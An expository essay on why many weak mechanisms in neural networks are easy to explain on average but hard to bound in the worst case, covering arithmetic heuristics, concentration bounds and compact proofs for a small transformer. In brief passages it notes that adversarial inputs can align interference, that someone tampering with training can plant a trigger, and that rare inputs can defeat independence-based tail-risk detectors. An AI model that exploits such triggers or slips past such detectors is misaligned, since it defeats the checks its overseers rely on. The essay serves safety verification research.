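# Average-case explanations and worst-case guarantees for neural networks with many weak mechanisms

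## Average-case explanations, worst-case guarantees and networks with many weak mechanisms

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers tuned by an automatic training process, instead of on rules that a programmer wrote. Nobody can tell what the program will do just by reading those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out after training, by finding the parts inside a network and establishing what each one computes.

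The approach works best where a few strong parts account for most of the network's behaviour. Many networks also seem to compute through a large number of weak mechanisms, parts that each have a small effect on the output and matter mainly in sum. After a researcher has described the strong parts, too many weak ones remain to describe one by one. The researcher can still learn a good deal about them statistically. The result is an average-case explanation, which predicts the network's behaviour in expectation over a stated distribution of inputs. A worst-case guarantee is much stronger. It comes with a proof that a statement holds for every input in a stated set, or a proof that limits how often the statement fails.

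### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers tuned during training, and they stay fixed afterward. The network processes each input in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list on. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

Most of the evidence below comes from language models, networks that take in a text and give a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer of such a model contains neurons. Neuron $i$ computes one activation $h_i$ from the layer's input and adds $h_i v_i$ to the layer's output, where $v_i$ is the neuron's fixed list of weights. The neurons' joint output is the sum $\sum_i h_i v_i$. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, that sum has 14,336 terms in each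 of 32 layers, and training can spread one job over hundreds of them.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. A feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of activations, rather than a single neuron. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, but the directions then overlap, so a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. Anthropic researchers describe a related side effect in the Transformer Circuits Thread. In one trained model, the largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it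 makes the prediction worse. Connections like this are natural candidates for the long tail because a description of what the network does would probably omit them, yet they affect its answers.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that does the computation for one task. To explain a behaviour mechanistically is to name such a circuit, say what each part responds to and what it contributes, and show by experiment that the behaviour depends on those parts in the way the account predicts. The standard experiment is an ablation. The researcher replaces the activity of some part with something else, such as zero or the part's average value, and measures how much the output changes. (The choice of replacement can matter a good deal.)

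### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, chiefly Llama-3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They wrote two-number problems for each of the four basic operations and kept only those the model completed correctly. They then replaced parts of the model's activity with activity recorded on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which parts affected the answer. A few components carried the two numbers to the "=" position, where neurons from about halfway through the network onwards produced the result.

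To score this circuit $c$, they set everything outside it to its average activity and computed its faithfulness:

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here $NL$ is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score any token gets. $NL(M)$ is its value for the intact model, and $NL(\emptyset)$ is its value when every part is set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The arithmetic circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of them) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

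Most of those neurons follow crude rules. One fires on subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number has a certain digit pattern. Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic matching procedure to sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such rule types. On their account, many neurons whose rules fit 158 each add a little to its score, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer, though no neuron works it out alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

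Their ablations support this picture. When they switched off every neuron of one rule type, accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. The model still got most of these problems right, partly because other rules favoured the same number. Their analysis of errors matters more for safety. They compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had *more* matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller. This suggests that a wrong answer need not involve a missing or broken part. The combined push can simply be a little too weak, which is hard to predict from a list of the parts.

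Later work confirms much of this and disputes some of it. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) posed the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found that a shared core of neurons was used for all three. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank further down the ranking, so the weaker neurons were more specific to one format.

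The dispute is about whether the strong part counts as an algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argue that models place numbers on a helix and add them roughly as one adds hours on a clock face. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Sheridan Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, 0.2% of layer 18, which respond periodically to the sum. The accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to even results could equally be part of a periodic representation. On one phrasing of a question about clock times, the intact model was right 86% of the time. It still scored 79% with every other neuron in the layer set to zero, but 48% with only the 28 set to zero, so other parts of the network could also do some of the addition.

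Redundancy of this kind can hide weak mechanisms from the most obvious test, which is to ablate neurons one at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then removed the six in every possible combination and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, zero when they are identical). The divergence was 0.06 with all six in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed. Removing a certain pair raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Not every group is redundant in this way. In one that copies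 words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the named parts leave over

How much a circuit explains depends heavily on how narrow the task is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed only about 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, but they tested this on sentences built from four templates. Shilov and colleagues instead searched for neuron groups on ordinary web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. On 10.3% of fresh prompts, one of their groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The other prompts may involve diffuse computation, or the search may have missed compact groups. Shilov and colleagues say that 10.3% is not an upper limit.

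Another line of work tries to list all of a network's features at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them, so that $x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \text{error}$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error across more than three hundred autoencoders. A linear function of $x$ predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. They suspect that the linearly predictable part contains features that a bigger dictionary would pick up. The nonlinear part is more troubling, because in middle layers it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew.

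Both portions of the remainder worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder affects behaviour. Larger autoencoders did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so the unexplained part is concentrated in particular contexts. This is indirect evidence for a long tail, but some of the error could come from the autoencoder or from dense structure that a sparse dictionary handles badly, and the experiments do not fully separate these explanations.

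A high overall score can hide almost all of what an explanation misses. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct, and the autoencoders left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. Across the models they tested, their standard autoencoders left between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance unexplained.

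Shi and colleagues collected other published figures and warn against comparing them. One group explained at least 65% of the activation variance in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Another traced the influence of inputs on outputs through an 18-layer model and found that 39% of it ran through unexplained error terms. A third judged that they had satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These figures are fractions of different things (variance, paths and prompts), and no conversion between them exists.

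### Three kinds of claim

Explanations and tests can support claims of very different strength about the same model. Let $M$ be a model, $x$ an input and $M(x)$ the model's output on $x$. Let $D$ be the assumed probability distribution over inputs. Let $q$ be a score for the quality of an output, $B$ the event that the output is bad in some specified way, and $S$ a set of inputs.

- The average score is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[q(x, M(x))]$.
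- The failure probability is $\Pr_{x \sim D}[B]$.
- The guarantee is that $B$ never happens, for any $x \in S$.

Suppose a phone app reads a recipe and reports whether the dish contains nuts. $D$ describes the recipes that people paste in during an ordinary week, $q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $B$ is the event that the app reports "no nuts" for a dish with nuts. $S$ might be every possible recipe of up to 300 words.

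An app can score 99.5% on average whether all its mistakes are harmless false alarms or all of them send somebody to hospital. The failure probability distinguishes these cases. If it is 1 in 10,000, the maker knows how often to expect trouble but not which recipes cause it. Such a low probability is also hard to measure, since 10,000 random test recipes would show no failure about 37% of the time. The guarantee rules out every dangerous answer on recipes in $S$. A single counterexample refutes it, but successful tests establish it only if they cover all of $S$, which is infeasible for 300-word texts. A guarantee also bounds the failure probability, since $\Pr_D[B] \le \Pr_D[x \notin S]$, but a bound on the failure probability does not imply a guarantee.

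The faithfulness of 0.96 for arithmetic is an average over only the problems that the model got right. To turn such an account into a guarantee, one would have to prove that no input makes all the weak mechanisms push the output in the same wrong direction, which is hard to prove for a sum of many small effects.

### Why rare behaviour matters

If a failure has probability $p$ per query and the model answers $N$ independent queries, the expected number of failures is $Np$. At one failure in ten million, a service that handled a hundred million queries a day would average about ten failures a day. That rate is fine if the failures are merely annoying, but poor if the model is helping someone build a weapon each time.

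The calculation also assumes that tomorrow's queries look like the tested ones. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. Suppose the recipe app fails only on ready-made frangipane, an almond filling, when the recipe doesn't mention almonds. In an ordinary week that is one recipe in 10,000. In early January, when French households bake galettes des rois, it might be one in 50, which makes failure 200 times as likely although the app has not changed. In general, if no input is more than $r$ times as common under the new distribution $D'$ as under $D$, then $\Pr_{D'}[B] \le r \Pr_D[B]$. Usually nobody knows $r$, and someone who wants the app to fail can make $r$ enormous by choosing the input.

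Real models show such shifts on very simple tasks. Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 2,520 multiplications in each of their three formats. It got 96.9% right as Python code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. Someone who had tested only the code version would have expected an error rate of about 3%, but the rate on word problems was about 35%.

Critics of mechanistic interpretability build on the same worry. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must compress the model, and that compression loses the edge cases on which safety depends. This is a strong objection to a circuit diagram that omits the long tail of weak mechanisms, but a weaker one to an account that keeps them in some mathematical form without describing each one. Researchers at the Alignment Research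 Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, are looking for an account of the second kind, which they hope to use to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, they write that they consider provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

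## Why many small effects are easy to average and hard to bound

Suppose a network's score on some question is the sum of 1,000 weak mechanisms, each of which adds either +0.01 or −0.01 on any input. The network makes an error when the sum exceeds 2, which happens only when more than 600 mechanisms add +0.01. Real networks are much messier, but this one is simple enough to work out in full.

The average of the sum is easy to compute because averages add, however the mechanisms are related. If each mechanism pushes up on half of the inputs, its average contribution is 0, so the average of the sum is 0. The variance is harder because it also depends on how each of the 499,500 pairs of mechanisms varies together. If the mechanisms are independent, meaning that what some of them do gives no information about the others, the pairs contribute nothing. The variance is then 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1, and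 its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.32. On most inputs the sum lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and an error at 2 is more than six standard deviations from the average.

The largest possible sum is 10, which happens if every mechanism pushes up. In general, $N$ independent mechanisms of size $a$ have a typical sum of about $a\sqrt{N}$ and a worst case of $aN$, so the gap between the two is a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. That is about 32 here, and about 120 for 14,336 equal neurons, the number in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the same job into smaller pieces makes the gap wider. With 100,000 mechanisms of size 0.001, the typical sum is still 0.32, but the worst case is 100. (A formal proof runs into the larger figure whenever the leftover terms are structureless noise, small terms with no known pattern, because it has to assume that they all line up.)

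### How unlikely an error is under independence

Sums of many small independent terms follow a bell curve closely, and the bell curve puts about 1 in 10 billion of its probability beyond 2. The approximation is less trustworthy that far from the centre, so a proved limit is useful too. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for independent terms that each stay within fixed limits. If term $i$ always lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and $S$ is the sum, then for any $t > 0$

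$$\Pr(S - \mathbb{E}[S] \ge t) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i (u_i - l_i)^2}\right)$$

Each mechanism has a range of 0.02, so the denominator is 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4. The numerator is 2 × 2² = 8, so the bound is $e^{-20}$, about 2 in a billion.

Hoeffding's inequality is a concentration inequality, one of a family of results that bound how often a sum strays far from its average. Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. *Tools for Bounding Probabilities* (Diochnos, 2020) gives the example of getting 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. If only the average number of heads is known, the chance of 80 or more can be bounded at 62.5%. Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance and lowers the bound to 2.8%. Hoeffding's inequality uses the independence of the tosses and lowers it to about 3 in 100 million. The actual chance is below 1 in a billion.

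For the 1,000 mechanisms, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of only 2.5% on the probability. The much smaller figure of 2 in a billion depends on the assumption that the mechanisms are independent.

### Slight correlations

Now suppose that every pair of mechanisms has a correlation of 0.01. This is a tiny departure from independence: two mechanisms agree on 50.5% of inputs instead of 50%. Writing $\rho$ for the correlation, the variance of the sum is

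$$N a^2 \left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right) = 0.1 \times 10.99 \approx 1.1$$

The standard deviation rises to about 1.05. If the sum still follows a bell curve, the chance that it exceeds 2 is nearly 3%, more than a hundred million times the original chance. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the chance to about 4 in a million.

This is because there are so many pairs of mechanisms. Once $\rho$ is much bigger than $1/N$, the standard deviation is close to $aN\sqrt{\rho}$, which grows in proportion to $N$, as the worst case does. At a correlation of 0.01, it stays at about a tenth of the worst case as $N$ grows.

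This kind of failure is easy to detect by measuring the variance of the sum. A few hundred inputs would be enough to show that the variance is eleven times what independence predicts. A researcher who studied only one pair could barely tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero even with 10,000 inputs, because the standard error would also be about 0.01.

### Rare inputs that line everything up

In a worse case, the mechanisms are independent on nearly every input, but on one input in a million all 1,000 push up and the sum is 10. This raises the variance by 0.1%, from 0.1 to about 0.1001, and the average by 0.00001. A test on 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing such an input, and its variance estimate would be uncertain by more than 1% anyway. Yet the failure rate is now one in a million, about 8,000 times the rate under independence.

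People now query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues). At a billion queries a day, the independent version of the example would fail about once a week, and the version with the rare input about a thousand times a day.

Statistics on single mechanisms and pairs cannot rule this out, however much data they use. For example, if a random 601 of the mechanisms push up on 2.39% of inputs, a random 498 on 51.46%, and a random 497 on the remaining 46.15%, then each mechanism still pushes up half the time, every pair is independent (up to the rounding in those percentages), and the variance is 0.1, as before. But the sum is 2.02 on 2.39% of inputs, so the network fails on about one input in 42.

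*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) studies how likely a sum is to be large when its terms are only pairwise independent. The sum has the same variance as it would if the terms were fully independent, so Chebyshev's inequality applies, but Hoeffding's doesn't. The paper also identifies cases in which Chebyshev's bound cannot be improved.

So means and variances do not determine tails (the probabilities of extreme values). Averages of higher powers give more information. In the one-in-a-million example, the average of the sum's sixth power rises from about 0.015 to about 1. But 10,000 random samples would almost certainly not include the input responsible, and the average estimated from them would still be about 0.015, so the information would have to come from something other than random testing.

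### What a clean test can establish

We can bound the failure rate without assuming that the effects are independent by running the network and counting failures. If the network fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after $n$ samples without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This is known as the "rule of three".

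After 10,000 clean samples, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10,000. In the example with the rare input, this limit is correct but very weak, since the true rate is one in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean samples, and showing that it is below the 1 in 10 billion that independence predicts takes about 30 billion. The difference between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion comes entirely from the assumption that the mechanisms are independent.

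Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs the rule with the question of how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, which also matters when testing networks. If a test catches only half of the failures that occur, the limit doubles to $6/n$. The rule also doesn't account for distribution shift.

### Alignment that an attacker can find

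Attackers find inputs on which small effects push the output in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this way why tiny changes to an image can fool an image classifier. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and for a 784-pixel image with weights of equal size, they move the score about 1/28 as far.

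"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel was shifted by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction. A larger network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, about as many as a network with no special training. Training on attacked images reduced this to 17.9%. The random noise made many small changes to each image, but they rarely combined to push the network towards the same error.

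The overlapping features from the previous section give a similar picture inside a network. If $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how active it is, reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive ($a_i = 0$), but an attacker can activate combinations of features that ordinary inputs never contain. To test whether attacks work this way, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to represent many classes in few dimensions. They compared the attacks that a standard search found with the mathematically best attack. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes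 in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. So the search came close to the worst case without using the theory. The best attack on large networks is unknown, but I see little reason to expect aligned interference to be harder to find there than in these toy networks.

### Errors that pass through layers

A deep network adds a further problem, because each layer's errors feed into the next layer. Suppose each of ten layers introduces an error of 0.01, and each can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of up to 3 (its worst-case gain). The error from the last layer stays at 0.01, the one from the layer before may triple, and the one from the first layer may triple nine times. The worst-case total is

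$$0.01 \times (1 + 3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^9) \approx 295$$

If the errors have random signs and the layers do not amplify them, their typical total is about 0.01 × √10, or 0.03. A bound of 295 is true but vacuous because the score never goes above 10.

Most of that gap comes from amplification. Without it, ten errors of 0.01 that line up perfectly add up to only 0.1. If each layer tripled every error, the typical total would still be about 209 even with random signs. The typical case is mild because a layer that triples differences in one direction may leave differences in most other directions unchanged.

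Bounds for real architectures have the same form. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses the basic rule that worst-case gains multiply when one function feeds into another. The error bound in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) is a sum over layers, with each layer's error multiplied by the gains of all the layers after it. Experiments show some of this growth. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) tested an image classifier by adding noise to one layer at a time, and accuracy fell further when the noise was in an earlier layer.

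Growth on ordinary inputs can be much smaller, though. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives that amplification levels off with depth if each layer's update shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of layers. The derivation assumes that a small disturbance has about the same relative effect on the output whichever layer it starts in. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) measured how much the activations grew at each layer in language models with up to seven billion weights, and the product of these growth ratios stayed below 530. But the ratios describe how activations grow on actual inputs. They do not limit how much a change to the activations could be amplified, so the product is a diagnostic and not a worst-case guarantee.

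Errors in different layers can also be related. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network whose first layer computes $h(x)$, a complicated yes-or-no function that looks like a coin flip, and passes it on along with $x$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always do, so the output is always 1. Someone who modelled the network one layer at a time, and could not see how $h$ depends on $x$, would treat the answers as two independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance that the output is 1.

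### When independence is a fair assumption

Rounding errors are probably the best-studied case of many small effects. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so each step of a long sum can be off by a small fraction $u$. Over $n$ steps, the classical worst-case bound on the total error grows like $nu$, while the probabilistic bound grows like $\sqrt{n}\,u$. According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing low-precision arithmetic on graphics chips, the probabilistic bound matches observed errors far better.

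Independence can fail even here. Ipsen and Zhou (2019), in *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, found that their bound based on independent errors stopped being an upper bound for long lists of non-negative numbers. They replaced independence with a weaker condition, that each error averages zero given all the errors before it. Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's, applies under that condition and gives the same limit of 2 in a billion for the 1,000 mechanisms.

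But the weaker condition is still hard for a trained network to meet. The weights are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the input, which all the mechanisms share. If the first few hundred activations are enough to identify the input, they also determine what the remaining mechanisms do. The number of possible inputs also limits independence. A thousand independent fair mechanisms need $2^{1000}$ equally likely patterns of pushes. If the input comes from a list of a million equally likely texts, at most 19 of the mechanisms can be fully independent, and any possible failure has a probability of at least one in a million. Assuming independence may still predict the ordinary spread of the sum very well, but a figure like 1 in 10 billion cannot be the probability of a failure under that distribution.

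Assuming that mechanisms are independent is easiest to defend for an untrained network with random weights, if the probability is over the choice of weights. It is also a reasonable first guess when mechanisms respond to unrelated properties of the input. The Alignment Research Center uses independence in roughly this way, as a default estimate to revise when someone points out structure. Training undermines the assumption because it adjusts all the weights together to reduce the same errors, as with the arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B that push towards the same answer.

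Training also does little to prevent rare coincidences. A failure on one input in a million adds only a millionth of its loss to the average that training reduces, so training strongly pushes interference to cancel on common inputs but barely does so on rare ones. Someone who tampers with training can also plant a trigger that makes the mechanisms line up.

A small error in an independence assumption can change a tail estimate by many orders of magnitude. The Alignment Research Center describes a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature drives each direction and is active on one input in a hundred, assuming independence gives a flagging probability of $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. But if one input in a million is of a kind that activates all 20 features, the true probability is at least $10^{-6}$.

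Text generated by language models shows a related pattern. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, generated millions of short stories with a small model and measured how hard each was to read. The scores were far from a bell curve, which they attribute to correlations between successive words. Such correlations make extreme outcomes more likely. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them a high probability. Treating each word as an independent draw would have put the chance of such a story at practically zero.

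## Formal proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

A formal proof about a network doesn't have to assume that the weak mechanisms act independently, but it must allow for every way they could combine. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much this lowers the accuracy that can be proved. They used networks small enough to run on every possible input, so they could compare each proved accuracy with the true one.

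The task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. Each of 151 networks started from different random weights and trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all sequences right.

### What the networks learned

The networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but they have only one layer and a single attention head. An attention head moves information from one position in a sequence to another. This one gives each of the four positions a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, each proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. It then uses those weights to average the information from the four positions. The result largely determines 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with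 the highest score.

In a network this simple, the computation splits into three paths. Each path amounts to a table with 64 rows and 64 columns.

- The query-key (QK) circuit sets the attention. Its entry $QK(q, t)$ is the score of a position that holds the number $t$ when the last number in the sequence is $q$.
- The output-value (OV) circuit turns attention into an answer. Its entry $OV(t, a)$ is the amount that full attention to the number $t$ adds to the score of the answer $a$.
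- The direct path bypasses the attention head. Its entry $D(q, a)$ is the amount that the last number $q$ adds to the score of the answer $a$ by itself.

For a sequence $t_1, t_2, t_3, t_4$, the score of the answer $a$ is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i \, OV(t_i, a) + D(t_4, a), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{QK(t_4, t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{QK(t_4, t_j)}}$$

This formula leaves out the effect of a number's position, which is tiny. When the researchers removed the position's influence on attention, accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

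The model learns to attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever the head attends to. In the QK table, the score rises by 1.24 on average for each increase of 1 in $t$, almost regardless of $q$, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the OV table, the entry for copying ($a = t$) exceeds the others in its row by about 22 on average. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, which matters very little because the largest of four random numbers is almost never that small. The entries of the direct path are small, at about 2.5.

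With these average figures, the 40 in the sequence 12, 7, 40, 38 gets about 92% of the weight and the 38 gets 8%, so the answer 40 beats the answer 38 by about 18. In the sequence 39, 39, 40, 39, the three smaller numbers together get 47% of the weight. The answer 40 then beats the answer 39 by only about 1.5, a margin the direct path could overturn. Sequences with several numbers just below the largest are therefore the hard ones.

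### What counts as a proof

Each theorem has the form $\bar s \ge b$, where $\bar s$ is a network's accuracy when all 16.8 million sequences are equally likely. A computation $C$ takes the network's weights and returns $b$, and a mathematical argument $Q$ proves that, for any weights, $C$ never returns more than the true accuracy. The complete proof for one network consists of $Q$ and a record of running $C$ on that network.

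Since $Q$ is short and the same for every network, the researchers measure the length of a proof by the number of floating-point operations (mostly additions and multiplications) in $C$. They don't count the time people spend finding a good $C$.

In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that two proofs of a network's accuracy are always available. One requires no computation and proves only that accuracy is at least 0%. The other runs the network on every input. It's also possible to run only some of the inputs and count the rest as errors. For an accurate network, running half of them proves an accuracy of about 50%. An explanation of the network helps only if it leads to a better bound than this partial check would give with the same amount of computation.

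The proof incorporates explanations using what Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation might set the unexplained parts of the network to their average values. Pessimal ablation sets them to whatever values hurt performance most, and an input counts as correct only if the network would still get it right. A proof needs this much harsher test because assuming average values would guarantee nothing about inputs on which the values are unusual.

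### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992, in about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion), which takes a minute or so. But every additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of operations by more than 64. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

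Proofs can be much shorter if they use the fact that the network finds the answer by attending to one token. In the sequence 12, 7, 40, 38, call 12 and 7 distractors, because they are neither the largest number nor the last. Gross and colleagues proved that two different distractors are never worse than two copies of whichever one does more harm. So if the network gets both 12, 12, 40, 38 and 7, 7, 40, 38 right, it also gets 12, 7, 40, 38 right. The proof then needs to check only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one repeated distractor. There are a few times 64³ of these (64³ is about 260,000), so they call this proof cubic.

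The head's output is a weighted average. The simplest worst case would allow any weights, including zero weight on the largest number, which gives an accuracy bound of 0%. The cubic proof avoids this by keeping the link between a number's size and its weight. It takes the worst case only over the order of the numbers, which hardly affects the answer.

The proof can underestimate the network's accuracy. For example, suppose the largest number is 40, the last number is 38, and two of the other three numbers are below 40. There are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. If 37 of the 40 possible distractors pass the check, the proof certifies 3 × 37² = 4,107 sequences. It counts the other 693 as errors, although the network may well get most of them right.

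Over all cases, the cubic proof shows that accuracy is at least 95.3%. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, a four-millionth of what brute force needs. Running sequences one by one with that many operations would prove an accuracy of about 0.00002%. The proof also works for longer sequences. In under two minutes, it proved accuracies of at least 94.1% for finding the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20.

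The 0.953 bound is a weak limit on failures, though, because it allows an error rate of 4.7%, nearly sixty times the true rate of 0.08%. Testing 10,000 random sequences would give a tighter limit. The network would make about eight errors, which is few enough to put the error rate below roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence. But unlike a test, the proof identifies a specific set of sequences, 95.3% of the total, on which the network is certain to be right.

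### Checking pairs instead of triples

Even a cubic proof would be expensive for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens. Gross and colleagues therefore built 100 sub-cubic strategies, which never go through all the triples. (With the brute-force and cubic proofs, this makes 102.)

The proof saves some computation by treating distractors in bulk. In the network that the researchers examined most closely, a distractor one below the largest number could add about 13 to the score of a wrong answer, compared with about 1.1 for a distractor three below and 0.3 for one four below. A distractor's exact value therefore hardly matters if it is far enough below the largest number. The proof chooses a gap, usually between 1 and 5, and assumes that every distractor beyond the gap does as much harm as the worst of them. It counts sequences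 with a distractor inside the gap as errors, which alone excludes about 6.9% of all sequences in that network.

The proof also has to add up effects that depend on different pairs of numbers, and this is where a careless worst case does the most damage. In simplified form, suppose that the right answer's margin is $f(x, y) + g(y, z)$. Here $x$ is the last number, $y$ is the largest number and $z$ is a competing wrong answer. A sub-cubic proof can go through the table for $f$ and the table for $g$, but not through every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Here is a made-up example with two values of each:

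| | $y = 20$ | $y = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ when $x = 5$ | 10 | 0 |
| $f$ when $x = 15$ | 11 | 2 |
| average of $f$ over $x$ | 10.5 | 1 |
| $g$ when $z = 3$ | 0 | 11 |
| $g$ when $z = 9$ | 1 | 12 |

The true minimum of $f + g$ is 10, at $x = 5$, $y = 20$, $z = 3$. Adding the smallest $f$ to the smallest $g$ gives 0 + 0 = 0, a valid but useless lower bound. It uses $f$ at $y = 50$ and $g$ at $y = 20$, but $y$ is the largest number in the sequence and can have only one value.

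The "mean+diff trick" repairs most of this. First, replace $f$ by its average over $x$. The sum of that average and $g$ depends only on $y$ and $z$, so the proof can go through it with the same $y$ in both terms, and its smallest value is 10.5 + 0 = 10.5. Then add the lowest value of $f$ minus its average, which is −1. The resulting bound is 9.5, very close to the true minimum of 10. In general, writing $\bar f(y)$ for the average,

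$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y) + g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y) - \bar f(y)]$$

This holds for any $f$ and $g$, but it is tight only if $f$ varies little with $x$. Understanding the network helps here, since the QK table shows that the last number has little influence on attention. For the 151 networks, the best sub-cubic proof gives a bound of 0.702 with the trick and 0.349 without it, in about 2²¹ operations (2 million) either way.

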